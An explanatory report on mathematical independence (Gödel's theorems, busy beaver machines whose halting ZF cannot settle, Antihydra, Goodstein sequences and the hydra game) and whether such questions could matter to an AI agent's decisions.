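# Could advanced AI meet mathematically independent questions that matter for its decisions?

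## What independence means and when it could affect a decision

In mathematical logic, a statement is independent of a set of axioms when the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leave some statements about whole numbers independent, provided an algorithm can recognise the axioms. Some of these statements concern whether a particular computer program ever stops or ever reaches a forbidden state. An AI system that writes and checks programs, or that builds another system to take over its work, has to reason about such questions. It could in principle face a choice where the better option depends on a fact that its axioms cannot establish. How likely this is depends on details of the logic, which are less troubling than Gödel's reputation suggests.

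### Axioms and proofs

A formal system consists of axioms, which are the starting statements, and rules of inference, which produce new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a line is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof. It can also generate every theorem, one after another, by going through all finite lists of statements and keeping those that are proofs.

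Two systems matter most here. Peano arithmetic (PA) has a handful of simple axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, together with induction. For any property φ that the language can express, induction is the axiom

φ(0) and (for every x, φ(x) implies φ(x + 1)) together imply φ(x) for every x.

Without induction, the remaining axioms form Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system that can still verify any particular calculation, such as 7 × 8 = 56. The other system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which permits choosing one member from each of infinitely many sets at once.

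A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement. A system is sound if everything it proves about whole numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property, and it is the property that matters for an agent that acts on what it proves.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a formal system F is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes.

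The proof begins with a code. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer file is one long number. "The number x codes a proof in F of the formula with code y" then becomes a claim about whole numbers, and F itself can check it for any particular x and y. Gödel next constructed a sentence G for which F proves this equivalence:

G is true if and only if F contains no proof of G.

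If F proves G, F can verify that proof, so it also proves that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G as well, so F is inconsistent. If F instead refutes G, it proves that some number codes a proof of G, although no number does, so F is unsound. A sound system therefore neither proves nor refutes G, and G is true because it has no proof. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of G that F can neither prove nor refute as long as F is consistent.

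Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The first half of the argument above, which shows that if F is consistent then G has no proof, is elementary enough to carry out inside F. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

The second theorem shows that axioms can be consistent but untrustworthy. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "ZFC is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom produces another consistent system. But the enlarged system proves that a program searching ZFC's theorems for a contradiction will eventually stop, though it never will. Aaronson (2018), a theoretical computer scientist, says in the blog post *Incompleteness ex machina* that, whatever one's philosophy of mathematics, the least we should ask of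 axioms is that if they imply a machine halts, it does halt when someone runs it. An agent using the enlarged axioms would never contradict itself, but it could wait forever for a result it had "proved" was coming.

Independence is always relative to a particular system, so neither of Gödel's theorems shows that some truths are beyond all proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that reading as a common misunderstanding. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved the same thing in 1936 by extending induction along a certain infinite ordering. Gödel's theorems also don't apply to some useful theories. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and that an algorithm can settle every statement in it. He showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry. Whether a robot arm of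 known shape can pass a known obstacle is a question of this kind, so it cannot be independent.

The incompleteness theorems apply equally to an AI and a human expert who work from axioms. Aaronson regards the old argument that the theorems put machines at a disadvantage to people as thoroughly debunked, because human mathematicians can't be certain of a formal system's unproved consistency either.

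### Single questions and families of questions

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, and confusing them makes independence look far more common than anyone has shown it to be. The word can describe a single statement that a given system neither proves nor refutes, which this report calls "independent". It can also describe an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every instance.

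The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. If some program H could always determine whether a program halts when its input is its own text, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, runs H on it and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop for ever if H's output is "halts" and stop if it is "never halts". H's output would therefore be wrong for D running on its own text, so H cannot exist.

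A single yes-or-no question, such as one about a fixed program, is never an undecidable problem, because either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

Still, an undecidable problem guarantees independent statements. If a sound set of axioms that can express claims about programs settled every halting question, a computer could answer any such question by generating theorems until either "this program halts" or "this program never halts" appeared. One of them would appear, and it would be true because the axioms are sound. This would be an algorithm for the halting problem, and no such algorithm exists, so the axioms must leave some halting questions open. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could store the answers to a finite number in a table and the algorithm would still work.

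The same argument works for other undecidable problems, such as whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four integer solutions and x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients. So for any sound axioms, there is such an equation that has no integer solution, but the axioms cannot prove that it has none.

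The argument doesn't show which instances are independent or how often a working programmer would encounter one. The halting problem is undecidable, and logicians have written explicit small programs for which ZFC can neither prove nor disprove halting. Yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. The presence of an undecidable problem in a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ever get stuck on it.

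### Why an independent halting question has the answer "never"

If a program halts, a finite record of its steps shows that it does. Each step is a small calculation on whole numbers, so even Robinson arithmetic can prove each step correct and therefore prove that the program halts. No such record exists for a program that never halts, so a proof requires a general argument about how the program behaves.

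Suppose that whether a program halts is independent of PA. If the program did halt, PA would prove it by listing the steps. PA doesn't prove it, so the program never halts. The same reasoning applies to every universal statement, meaning a claim that every whole number passes a check that a computer can carry out. If a number failed, PA would refute the claim by running the check on that number. So a proof that a universal statement is independent of PA also shows that the statement is true.

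Goldbach's conjecture, which Christian Goldbach proposed in a letter to Leonhard Euler in 1742, is a good test case. Its modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. A program could go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try every way of splitting each number into two primes, and halt when it finds a number that can't be split. The program would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

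The conjecture is still open as of December 2026. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of 4 December, still treats it as a conjecture and cites a computer search that confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A weaker relative has fallen. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, a Chinese news report from September 2026. (A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this.)

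Suppose a logician proved that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA. If the conjecture were false, some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes. A finite calculation would verify this, and PA can prove the results of such calculations, so PA would refute the conjecture. Independence rules that out, so no such number exists, the search program runs forever, and the conjecture is true. The independence proof, carried out in some system stronger than PA, would therefore also prove the conjecture.

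Until recently, the usual example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, which mathematicians can restate in universal form. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that proving the hypothesis independent would also prove it true. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around the proof checker Lean have verified the proof.

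Any proof that a statement is independent of ZFC must assume that ZFC is consistent, so the truth of the universal statement rests on that assumption too. Aaronson describes the extreme case, in which somebody proves that a famous universal conjecture is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC. ZFC could then never prove the conjecture, so mathematicians would have no conventional proof of it, but they could prove it from a large cardinal axiom, which asserts that certain very large infinite sets exist.

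An agent that has established the independence of a universal statement knows that the statement is true. It learns much less from merely failing to find a proof, because the statement may be independent, may have a proof longer than any the agent tried, or may be false with a first counterexample beyond the range of the search. The agent may be unable to tell these cases apart.

The reasoning also applies only to universal statements whose counterexamples a finite calculation could confirm. The claim "this program halts on every input" is not one of these, because a counterexample would be an input on which the program runs forever, and a finite calculation may not reveal that. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, has the same form, since no amount of counting could show that the pairs have run out. The independence of such a statement does not by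 itself show whether it is true.

### Infinite sets and whole numbers

The most famous independent statement is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set of real numbers has a size strictly between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this case from Gödel's sentences. Anyone who accepts that a system is consistent can see that its Gödel sentence is true, but Cohen's result gives no indication of whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or without a truth value.

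Accepting or rejecting the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis cannot change whether a program halts, because of a property that logicians call absoluteness. Gödel showed that every universe of sets that obeys ZF contains a constructible universe, made up only of sets that can be defined in stages from earlier sets. Both principles hold there. The two universes have the same whole numbers, and a program's run is a sequence of calculations on whole numbers, so each program behaves identically in both. Suppose ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis proves that a certain program never halts. The program then never halts in the constructible universe, so it never halts in the original universe either. Since this holds for every universe that obeys ZF, ZF alone proves that the program never halts. Cohen's method for building universes where the continuum hypothesis fails, known as forcing,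 also leaves the whole numbers unchanged, although it adds new sets. Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem of 1961 extends the agreement between a universe and its constructible part from statements about whole numbers to many statements about sets of whole numbers.

Large cardinal axioms, by contrast, prove new facts about whole numbers, starting with the consistency of ZFC. They therefore prove that certain programs never halt when ZFC cannot settle the question. Logicians rank systems by consistency strength, which depends on which systems can prove which others consistent. Adding a large cardinal axiom to ZFC raises its consistency strength, while adding the continuum hypothesis does not. An agent that cares only about what programs do can ignore the continuum hypothesis, but it may have some use for an opinion on large cardinals.

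### Four questions to ask of a decision

That a statement is independent does not yet make it matter to anybody. Four questions help to judge whether it could:

1. Is the statement bounded in time and size?
2. Does any available action pay differently depending on the answer?
3. Would a widely accepted stronger axiom settle it?
4. Did it arise naturally, or did someone build it to be independent?

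Suppose an agent must choose between two controllers for a pump. Controller A is worth 100 if it never enters a certain fault state and −1,000 if it ever does. Controller B is always worth 60. "A never enters the fault state" is a universal statement about a program, so it could in principle be independent of the agent's axioms.

If the pump is retired after ten years and the controller takes a thousand steps a second, only about the first 3 × 10¹¹ steps matter. Whether A reaches the fault within that many steps is a finite question. No bounded question of this kind is independent of PA or any stronger theory, because in the worst case a proof can list all the possibilities. Bounds on memory have a similar effect. A program that takes no outside input and has n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or begun to repeat itself. But the number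 of possibilities can be too large to check in practice. With only 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a controller that reads sensors can face a comparable number of input histories. Much of what looks like independence is really a case where a proof exists but finding it would take too much computation.

A question is decision-relevant if its answer affects how well some available action turns out. The pump question qualifies, at least if the pump has no retirement date, because A beats B by 40 if the fault never occurs and loses by 1,060 if it does. But the stakes depend heavily on the agent's other options. Suppose it can fit A with a cut-off switch, and the combination is worth 90 without a fault and 65 with one. The combination beats B in both cases, and an agent that installs it without knowing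 the answer is at most 10 worse off than if it had known. Being able to monitor and stop a process often lowers the stakes of an unbounded question in this way, but they remain high when a commitment can't be reversed. Even then, an agent can act without a proof. If it must choose between plain A and B, A is the better bet once it thinks a fault-free future is more than about 96 per cent likely.

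*Stronger axioms.* If PA cannot show that A is safe but ZFC can, an engineer who accepts ZFC can rely on the ZFC proof. Some questions that are independent of ZFC can be settled by stronger axioms. For example, large cardinal axioms settle a long-standing question about whether certain definable sets of real numbers have a well-behaved notion of size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accepting these axioms more controversial, though many set theorists find them plausible. An agent cannot simply add whatever axiom would answer its question, since the resulting system may be unsound. Aaronson notes that no algorithm makes such choices infallibly, but he replies that an AI would not need to be infallible to change the world, only as good as people or better. That seems right for an agent free to revise its axioms, but it is less reassuring for an agent designed to act only on proofs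 from one fixed system. Such an agent cannot certify the system from within because, by Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this system proves S, then S is true" already proves S.

Gödel's own sentences, written out in full, are enormous formulas of no interest apart from his theorem. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a much more natural example, a statement about colouring finite collections that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Others followed, although logicians still dispute how natural even these are. At the end of 2018 Aaronson wrote that nobody yet knew whether any of the major open problems outside set theory was independent, and he named P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis and the Yang–Mills mass gap. An agent designing a pump will seldom meet, by accident, a statement that somebody built to be independent. But an adversary could deliberately give the agent a program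 that halts only if the agent's own axioms are inconsistent. Such a statement could also arise in the agent's own work, when it has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

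## Small programs whose halting set theory cannot settle

The shortest known program that halts only if set theory is inconsistent fits in a little over 500 bytes, even though it needs the axioms, the rules of inference and a procedure for generating every possible proof. Since 2016, a handful of people have been looking for shorter versions, lately with help from AI models.

### Turing machines and busy beaver numbers

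To compare the lengths of programs fairly, researchers need a fixed language with few built-in conveniences, and they mostly use Turing machines. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and is always in one of n states. Each state has two instructions, one for reading 0 and one for reading 1. An instruction either halts the machine or specifies the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the state to enter next. Researchers measure the program's length by its number of states.

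A simple machine has two states, A and B, and starts in state A on a tape of zeros. In state A, it writes 1 and switches to B, moving right if the cell held 0 and left if it held 1. In state B, it halts if the cell holds 1. Otherwise, it writes 1, moves left and returns to A. Working through these rules by hand shows that the machine halts on its sixth step.

The busy beaver number BB(n), which Tibor Radó defined in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a tape of zeros. No halting two-state machine runs longer than the one above, so BB(2) = 6, and the next two values are BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. There are only (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines with n states, so BB(n) is a definite number for every n. But no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n, because it could be used to solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps,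 and if it was still running, it would never halt.

Suppose a machine with N states generates every proof in ZF, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because the proof would establish ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Unless ZF is unsound, it also cannot prove that the machine halts.

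ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(N) either. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) explains that if it could, ZF could also prove that the machine never halts, by simulating it for BB(N) steps and verifying that it was still running. The same holds for every number of states above N. So any sound axioms can prove the values of only finitely many busy beaver numbers, and the size of the smallest proof-searching machine limits how many.

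### From 7,910 states to 215

Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. It searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman devised. Showing that ZF cannot settle whether the machine halts requires assuming that a theory stronger than ZF is consistent. Nobody could design such a machine by hand, so they wrote a programming language and a compiler that keeps the number of states low at the expense of everything else, including speed. Their first version had roughly 400,000 states. They reduced this by making the machine write a program onto its own tape and then run it with a built-in interpreter.

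Stefan O'Rear dropped the graph statement and built a machine that searches directly for a contradiction in ZF, which removed the extra assumption and brought the count to 748 states. Later designers replaced ZF with other theories, which works if the new theory is inconsistent exactly when ZF is. Andrew Wade's 432-state machine leaves out the axiom of regularity, which forbids sets that contain themselves and doesn't affect whether the theory is consistent. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, pointed out that the theory used by Elliot Glazer's 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom schema (a template for infinitely many axioms).

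The main steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page on the site where busy beaver researchers pool their results, were these:

| States | Date | Found by | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none listed |
| 748 | by 2020 | Stefan O'Rear | none listed |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | none listed |
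| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

ChatGPT helped to find two of the October machines, and Claude helped to write the formal proofs for all three machines that have one. Rocq, like Lean, is a proof checker. The proofs matter because no one can test these machines by running them. In 2020 Aaronson warned that many results in the field came from forum posts and code repositories and might still contain bugs, and he hoped they would be formally verified.

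The September issue of *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, records that Mira had already announced machines with 387, 314 and 256 states that month, all found with GPT-6 Astra. None of them appears in the wiki's table of records.

In early November 2026, the smallest machine in the table for ZF still had 215 states. A 192-state machine followed on 16 November, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory. New Foundations has lower consistency strength than ZF but higher than PA, so ZF can prove that this machine never halts and PA cannot. According to theHigherGeometer, a contributor called svennik-alt-account found the machine with GPT-6 Astra, which also supplied the idea for a new proof about the strength of New Foundations, and Claude Fable 5.2 formalized that proof in Lean.

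The 192-state machine is therefore the smallest of these for PA. Matthew House built a 372-state machine specifically for PA in February 2026, but the later 215-state machine for ZF is smaller and also works for PA, since PA cannot settle whether ZF is consistent either.

House also built a machine for a stronger theory. He took Wade's 432-state machine and added the axiom of choice and a statement equivalent to the existence of arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, a kind of large cardinal. The result has 493 states, only 61 more than Wade's. An agent that accepts subtle cardinals can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but it faces the same problem again with House's machine. With the techniques of October 2026, the number of states would presumably be much lower.

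### BB(5), BB(6) and Antihydra

BB(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved, with a proof checked in Rocq, that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the proofs for the last two machines followed within days, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Rocq's own logic is stronger than ZF, but the proof uses nothing that ZF can't formalise. So the first busy beaver number whose value ZF cannot prove is between BB(6) and BB(215).

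BB(6) is still open. One six-state machine halts after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. On 30 October 2026, nobody had shown whether 608 six-state machines halt or run forever, or 1,303 if machines known to have the same outcome are counted separately, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The comparable figure at the end of 2025 was 1,326, according to BusyBeaverWiki's dated lists. AI models played a larger part in the work on BB(6) than in the work on BB(5), both in determining whether machines halt and in formalising the proofs.

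The best known of the 608 is Antihydra, which a contributor called mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its six states carry out a simple loop on two numbers, x and a counter c, which start at 8 and 0:

1. If x is even, add 2 to c. If x is odd, subtract 1 from c.
2. If c is now −1, halt.
3. Otherwise replace x by 3x/2, rounded down, and go back to the first step.

The first six rounds go as follows:

| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 |
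|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c after the round | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Antihydra halts only if the odd values of x at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The rule for x doesn't appear to favour either, so it is natural to model each round as the toss of a fair coin. On average c then rises by ½ per round. Let P(c) be the chance that the counter ever reaches −1 from its present value c. It goes next to c − 1 or c + 2 with equal probability, so

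P(c) = ½P(c − 1) + ½P(c + 2).

The solution that equals 1 at c = −1 and shrinks towards 0 as c grows is P(c) = r^(c + 1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A machine of this type that starts at c = 0 therefore has a 62 per cent chance of halting. After Antihydra's sixth round, the chance is below 1 per cent. Researchers have followed Antihydra for 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, where c is above 137 billion. On the coin-toss model, the remaining chance is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*.

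Such estimates can fail. The five-state champion runs a similar loop, starting from 0 and halting when its number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. According to Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, a typical starting value lasts about three rounds. This machine lasts 15, against odds of about 300 to 1. But it is the longest-running of some 17 trillion five-state machines, and it would be strange if none of them had a lucky run. There are only about 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state machines, too few for similar luck to make it likely that Antihydra halts. A greater weakness is that the estimate treats the parity of x like a coin toss. The values of x follow a fixed rule, and a pattern in their parity could in principle appear later, although the first 275 billion show an even balance.

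To turn the estimate into a proof, someone would have to control the parity of the whole-number parts of K(3/2)ⁿ for a certain constant K, and mathematicians don't know how to do this. Kurt Mahler's related question about powers of 3/2 has been open for decades. Brubaker also compares Antihydra with the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd x by 3x + 1. Nobody has shown that a solution to one would solve the other, but similar methods might work for both.

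None of this is evidence that Antihydra's halting is independent of ZF, or even of PA. There is a proof that ZF, if consistent and sound, cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts, whereas nobody has yet found an argument that settles whether Antihydra halts. A proof that Antihydra's halting is independent of PA would show that it never halts, for the reason given earlier for universal statements.

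The wiki also lists six-state machines that probably halt, but only after runs far too long to simulate. If they do halt, PA can prove it, as it can for any program that halts, so the question is not independent of PA. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a larger example, a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis established that the machine runs forever.

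### How few states might be enough

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20), and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). He gave two reasons for the ZF conjecture. First, people had only recently begun looking for smaller machines whose halting ZF cannot settle, and they had already cut the number of states from more than a million to fewer than a thousand. Second, machines with five or six states already lead to problems like the Collatz conjecture, so he doubted that independence would require many more states.

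The drop from 748 to 215 states fits his first reason. So does the history of Goldbach's conjecture. The smallest known machine that searches for a counterexample had 4,888 states when Aaronson announced the 2016 results in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, and 27 by 2020. But a Goldbach search needs little more than a loop and some arithmetic, while a search through proofs has to encode a whole logic. Getting to 20 states may require a quite different kind of independent statement, perhaps a rule about numbers that resembles Antihydra's.

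His second reason seems weaker. John Conway proved that a generalised version of the Collatz problem is undecidable, but that doesn't make its small instances independent. Aaronson himself notes that when a simple family of problems can encode any computation, the input that produces independence usually has to contain something like a program that lists ZF's theorems, so it isn't simple.

Finding a machine with 20 or fewer states and proving that ZF cannot settle whether it halts would confirm the conjecture about ZF. Refuting it would require determining BB(20) within ZF, which Aaronson thinks would be astronomically harder than settling P versus NP. Decisive evidence is therefore much more likely to confirm the conjecture than to refute it, so a long wait without a refutation would be only weak evidence for it. The conjecture could also be true without anyone ever knowing it, if some disorderly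 20-state machine runs forever for no reason that ZF can express. A more modest test is foreseeable for PA. If mathematicians settle all the remaining six-state machines by methods that PA can formalise, they will have shown that PA's limit is at least seven states.

The 215-state record shows that an agent judging software can't assume ZF can settle what a program does just because the program is short. The machine's instruction table takes about 4,200 bits, roughly the length of a short paragraph, and an adversary could hide that in almost any codebase. But its designers chose every part of it to make its halting independent of ZF, so its small size doesn't show how often independence occurs in code written for other purposes. The machine also matters only to an agent that has a stake in whether it runs forever, such as a wager.

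Antihydra looks much more like something a programmer could write by accident. Its loop takes only a few lines of Python. No proof of whether it stops is known, so an agent that insisted on one would be stuck today, even if one exists. In practice, programmers usually cap the number of rounds.

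## Goodstein sequences and the hydra game

Nobody knows whether Antihydra stops, but mathematicians have had a proof since 1944 that every Goodstein sequence ends. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. Goodstein sequences are therefore a good test of how much an agent would lose by reasoning only in PA.

### Goodstein sequences

Writing a number in hereditary base 3 means writing it as a sum of powers of 3, then writing the exponents the same way, and so on until no number above 3 appears. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives the example 34 = 3³ + 3·2 + 1. Replacing every 3 with a 4, including the one in the exponent, gives 4⁴ + 4·2 + 1 = 265.

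A Goodstein sequence starts from any whole number, written in hereditary base 2. Each step replaces the base b with b + 1 throughout and then subtracts 1. The sequence ends if it reaches 0.

The sequence that starts from 3 begins with 3 written in base 2, which is 2 + 1. Changing the 2 to 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In base 3 this is the base itself, so it becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. In base 4, 3 is a single digit, so changing the base no longer affects it and each remaining step only subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

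The Goodstein sequence that starts at 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60, 83 and 109. The terms keep rising until they reach 3·2^402,653,210 − 1, stay there for 3·2^402,653,209 steps, and then fall by 1 at a time. The sequence reaches 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

### The hydra

In the same 1982 paper, Kirby and Paris described a game that behaves similarly. The hydra is a tree with a head at the tip of every branch, and Hercules cuts off one head at each stage. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing else happens. Otherwise, the hydra grows new copies of the damaged branch from the node two steps below the severed head, one copy at stage 1, two at stage 2, and so on. Hercules wins when no heads remain.

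Suppose a single neck rises from the root and forks into two heads. The first cut leaves one head on the neck, and one copy grows, so there are now two necks with one head each. The second cut turns one of these necks into a bare stump, which counts as a head, and two copies of it grow. The hydra now has three heads on the root and one on a neck. Hercules needs 13 cuts in all if he clears the three heads on the root next, but only 10 if he cuts the head on the neck next, because fewer copies grow at an earlier stage.

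A slightly taller hydra can take vastly more cuts to kill. If Hercules always clears the heads on the root first, a single head on a neck of three segments takes 37 cuts. With four segments, the number of cuts is far larger than the length of the Goodstein sequence that starts at 4.

### Why both always end

The proof uses ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers of ωs is ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the smallest solution of ω^x = x. Every ordinal below ε₀ is a sum of powers of ω with whole-number coefficients, and the exponents are sums of the same kind, as in hereditary base notation with ω as the base. We compare two of these ordinals by their highest powers first, then by the coefficients of those powers,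 then by the next powers down.

The proof needs one fact about ordinals, that they cannot keep falling forever. If a falling sequence starts at ω, the next ordinal must be a whole number, perhaps a million, and then at most a million steps remain. If it starts at ω², the next ordinal has the form ω·k + n, where k and n are whole numbers. After at most n further steps, k has to drop. A much larger n may then appear, but k can drop no more times than its starting value. Sequences that start at higher ordinals can be delayed in more of these ways, but they still end after finitely many steps.

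Now replace the base in each term of a Goodstein sequence with ω. The sequence from 4 begins like this:

| Base | Term | Hereditary notation | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

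The ordinals decrease at every step, even while the terms grow. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both the old base and the new one. Subtracting 1 then gives a smaller number in the same base. Numbers written in the same base compare the same way as their ordinals, so the ordinal gets smaller too. Since the ordinals can't decrease forever, some term must be 0. The argument doesn't depend on how quickly the base grows, so the sequence would still end if the base jumped from 2 to a million in one step.

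Dershowitz and Moser (2007), in *The Hydra Battle Revisited*, present Kirby and Paris's similar proof for the hydra. Each head gets the ordinal 0, and every other node gets the sum of ω^α for the ordinals α of the nodes directly above it, with the largest terms first. The forked hydra starts at ω², and the first two cuts take it to ω·2 and then ω + 3. Each cut either removes a term or replaces it with a finite number of smaller ones, so the ordinal at the root always falls, and Hercules wins whichever heads he chooses.

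### What PA cannot prove

PA can prove that any particular Goodstein sequence ends, because a proof can list all the terms, just as it can list the steps of any program that halts. For the sequence starting from 4, such a proof would have more than 10^121,000,000 lines. Much shorter proofs exist, because PA can use induction on the ordinals below any particular tower of ωs, and the ordinal of each starting number lies below some such tower. But PA cannot prove the single statement that every Goodstein sequence ends.

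The obstacle is how fast the lengths grow. Logicians say that PA proves a function total if it proves that some program for computing the function halts on every input. To measure growth, fix a strategy for Hercules and let H(α, n) be the stage number when a hydra with ordinal α dies, if the battle starts at stage n. Then

H(0, n) = n, and otherwise H(α, n) = H(α′, n + 1),

where α′ is the ordinal after the cut at stage n. Dershowitz and Moser show that these are the Hardy functions, which logicians already used as a scale for growth. In their version of the game, the cut at stage n leaves n copies of the damaged branch instead of n + 1, which makes the formulas simpler:

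- H(ω, n) = 2n + 1.
- H(ω², n) = 2ⁿ(n + 2) − 1.
- H(ω³, n) is larger than a tower of n twos.

*Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness* (Cheng, 2024) states Stan Wainer's theorem connecting this scale to PA. For each α below ε₀, PA proves that H(α, n) is total, and every function that PA proves total eventually stays below one of these. If the hydra starts as a single head on a neck of n + 1 segments, its ordinal is a tower of n ωs, so the number of cuts it takes eventually exceeds H(α, n) for every fixed α below ε₀. PA therefore cannot prove that all these battles end, though it can prove this for hydras whose initial height has a fixed limit. E. A. Cichon showed in 1983 that the lengths of Goodstein sequences also outgrow every function in the scale.

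Gentzen also used the ordinals below ε₀ to prove PA consistent. He assigned one to every PA proof and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. The ordinals cannot decrease forever, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. If PA could prove that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever, it could prove its own consistency.

Goodstein knew this work, and Rathjen thinks he came close to finding a natural independent statement in the 1940s. The first version of his paper claimed that number theory could not prove his theorem. Paul Bernays, the referee, objected that the language of PA cannot express the theorem, because the theorem allowed the bases to follow any increasing sequence. Goodstein removed the claim, though he could have kept it by restricting the bases to sequences that a simple kind of program can compute.

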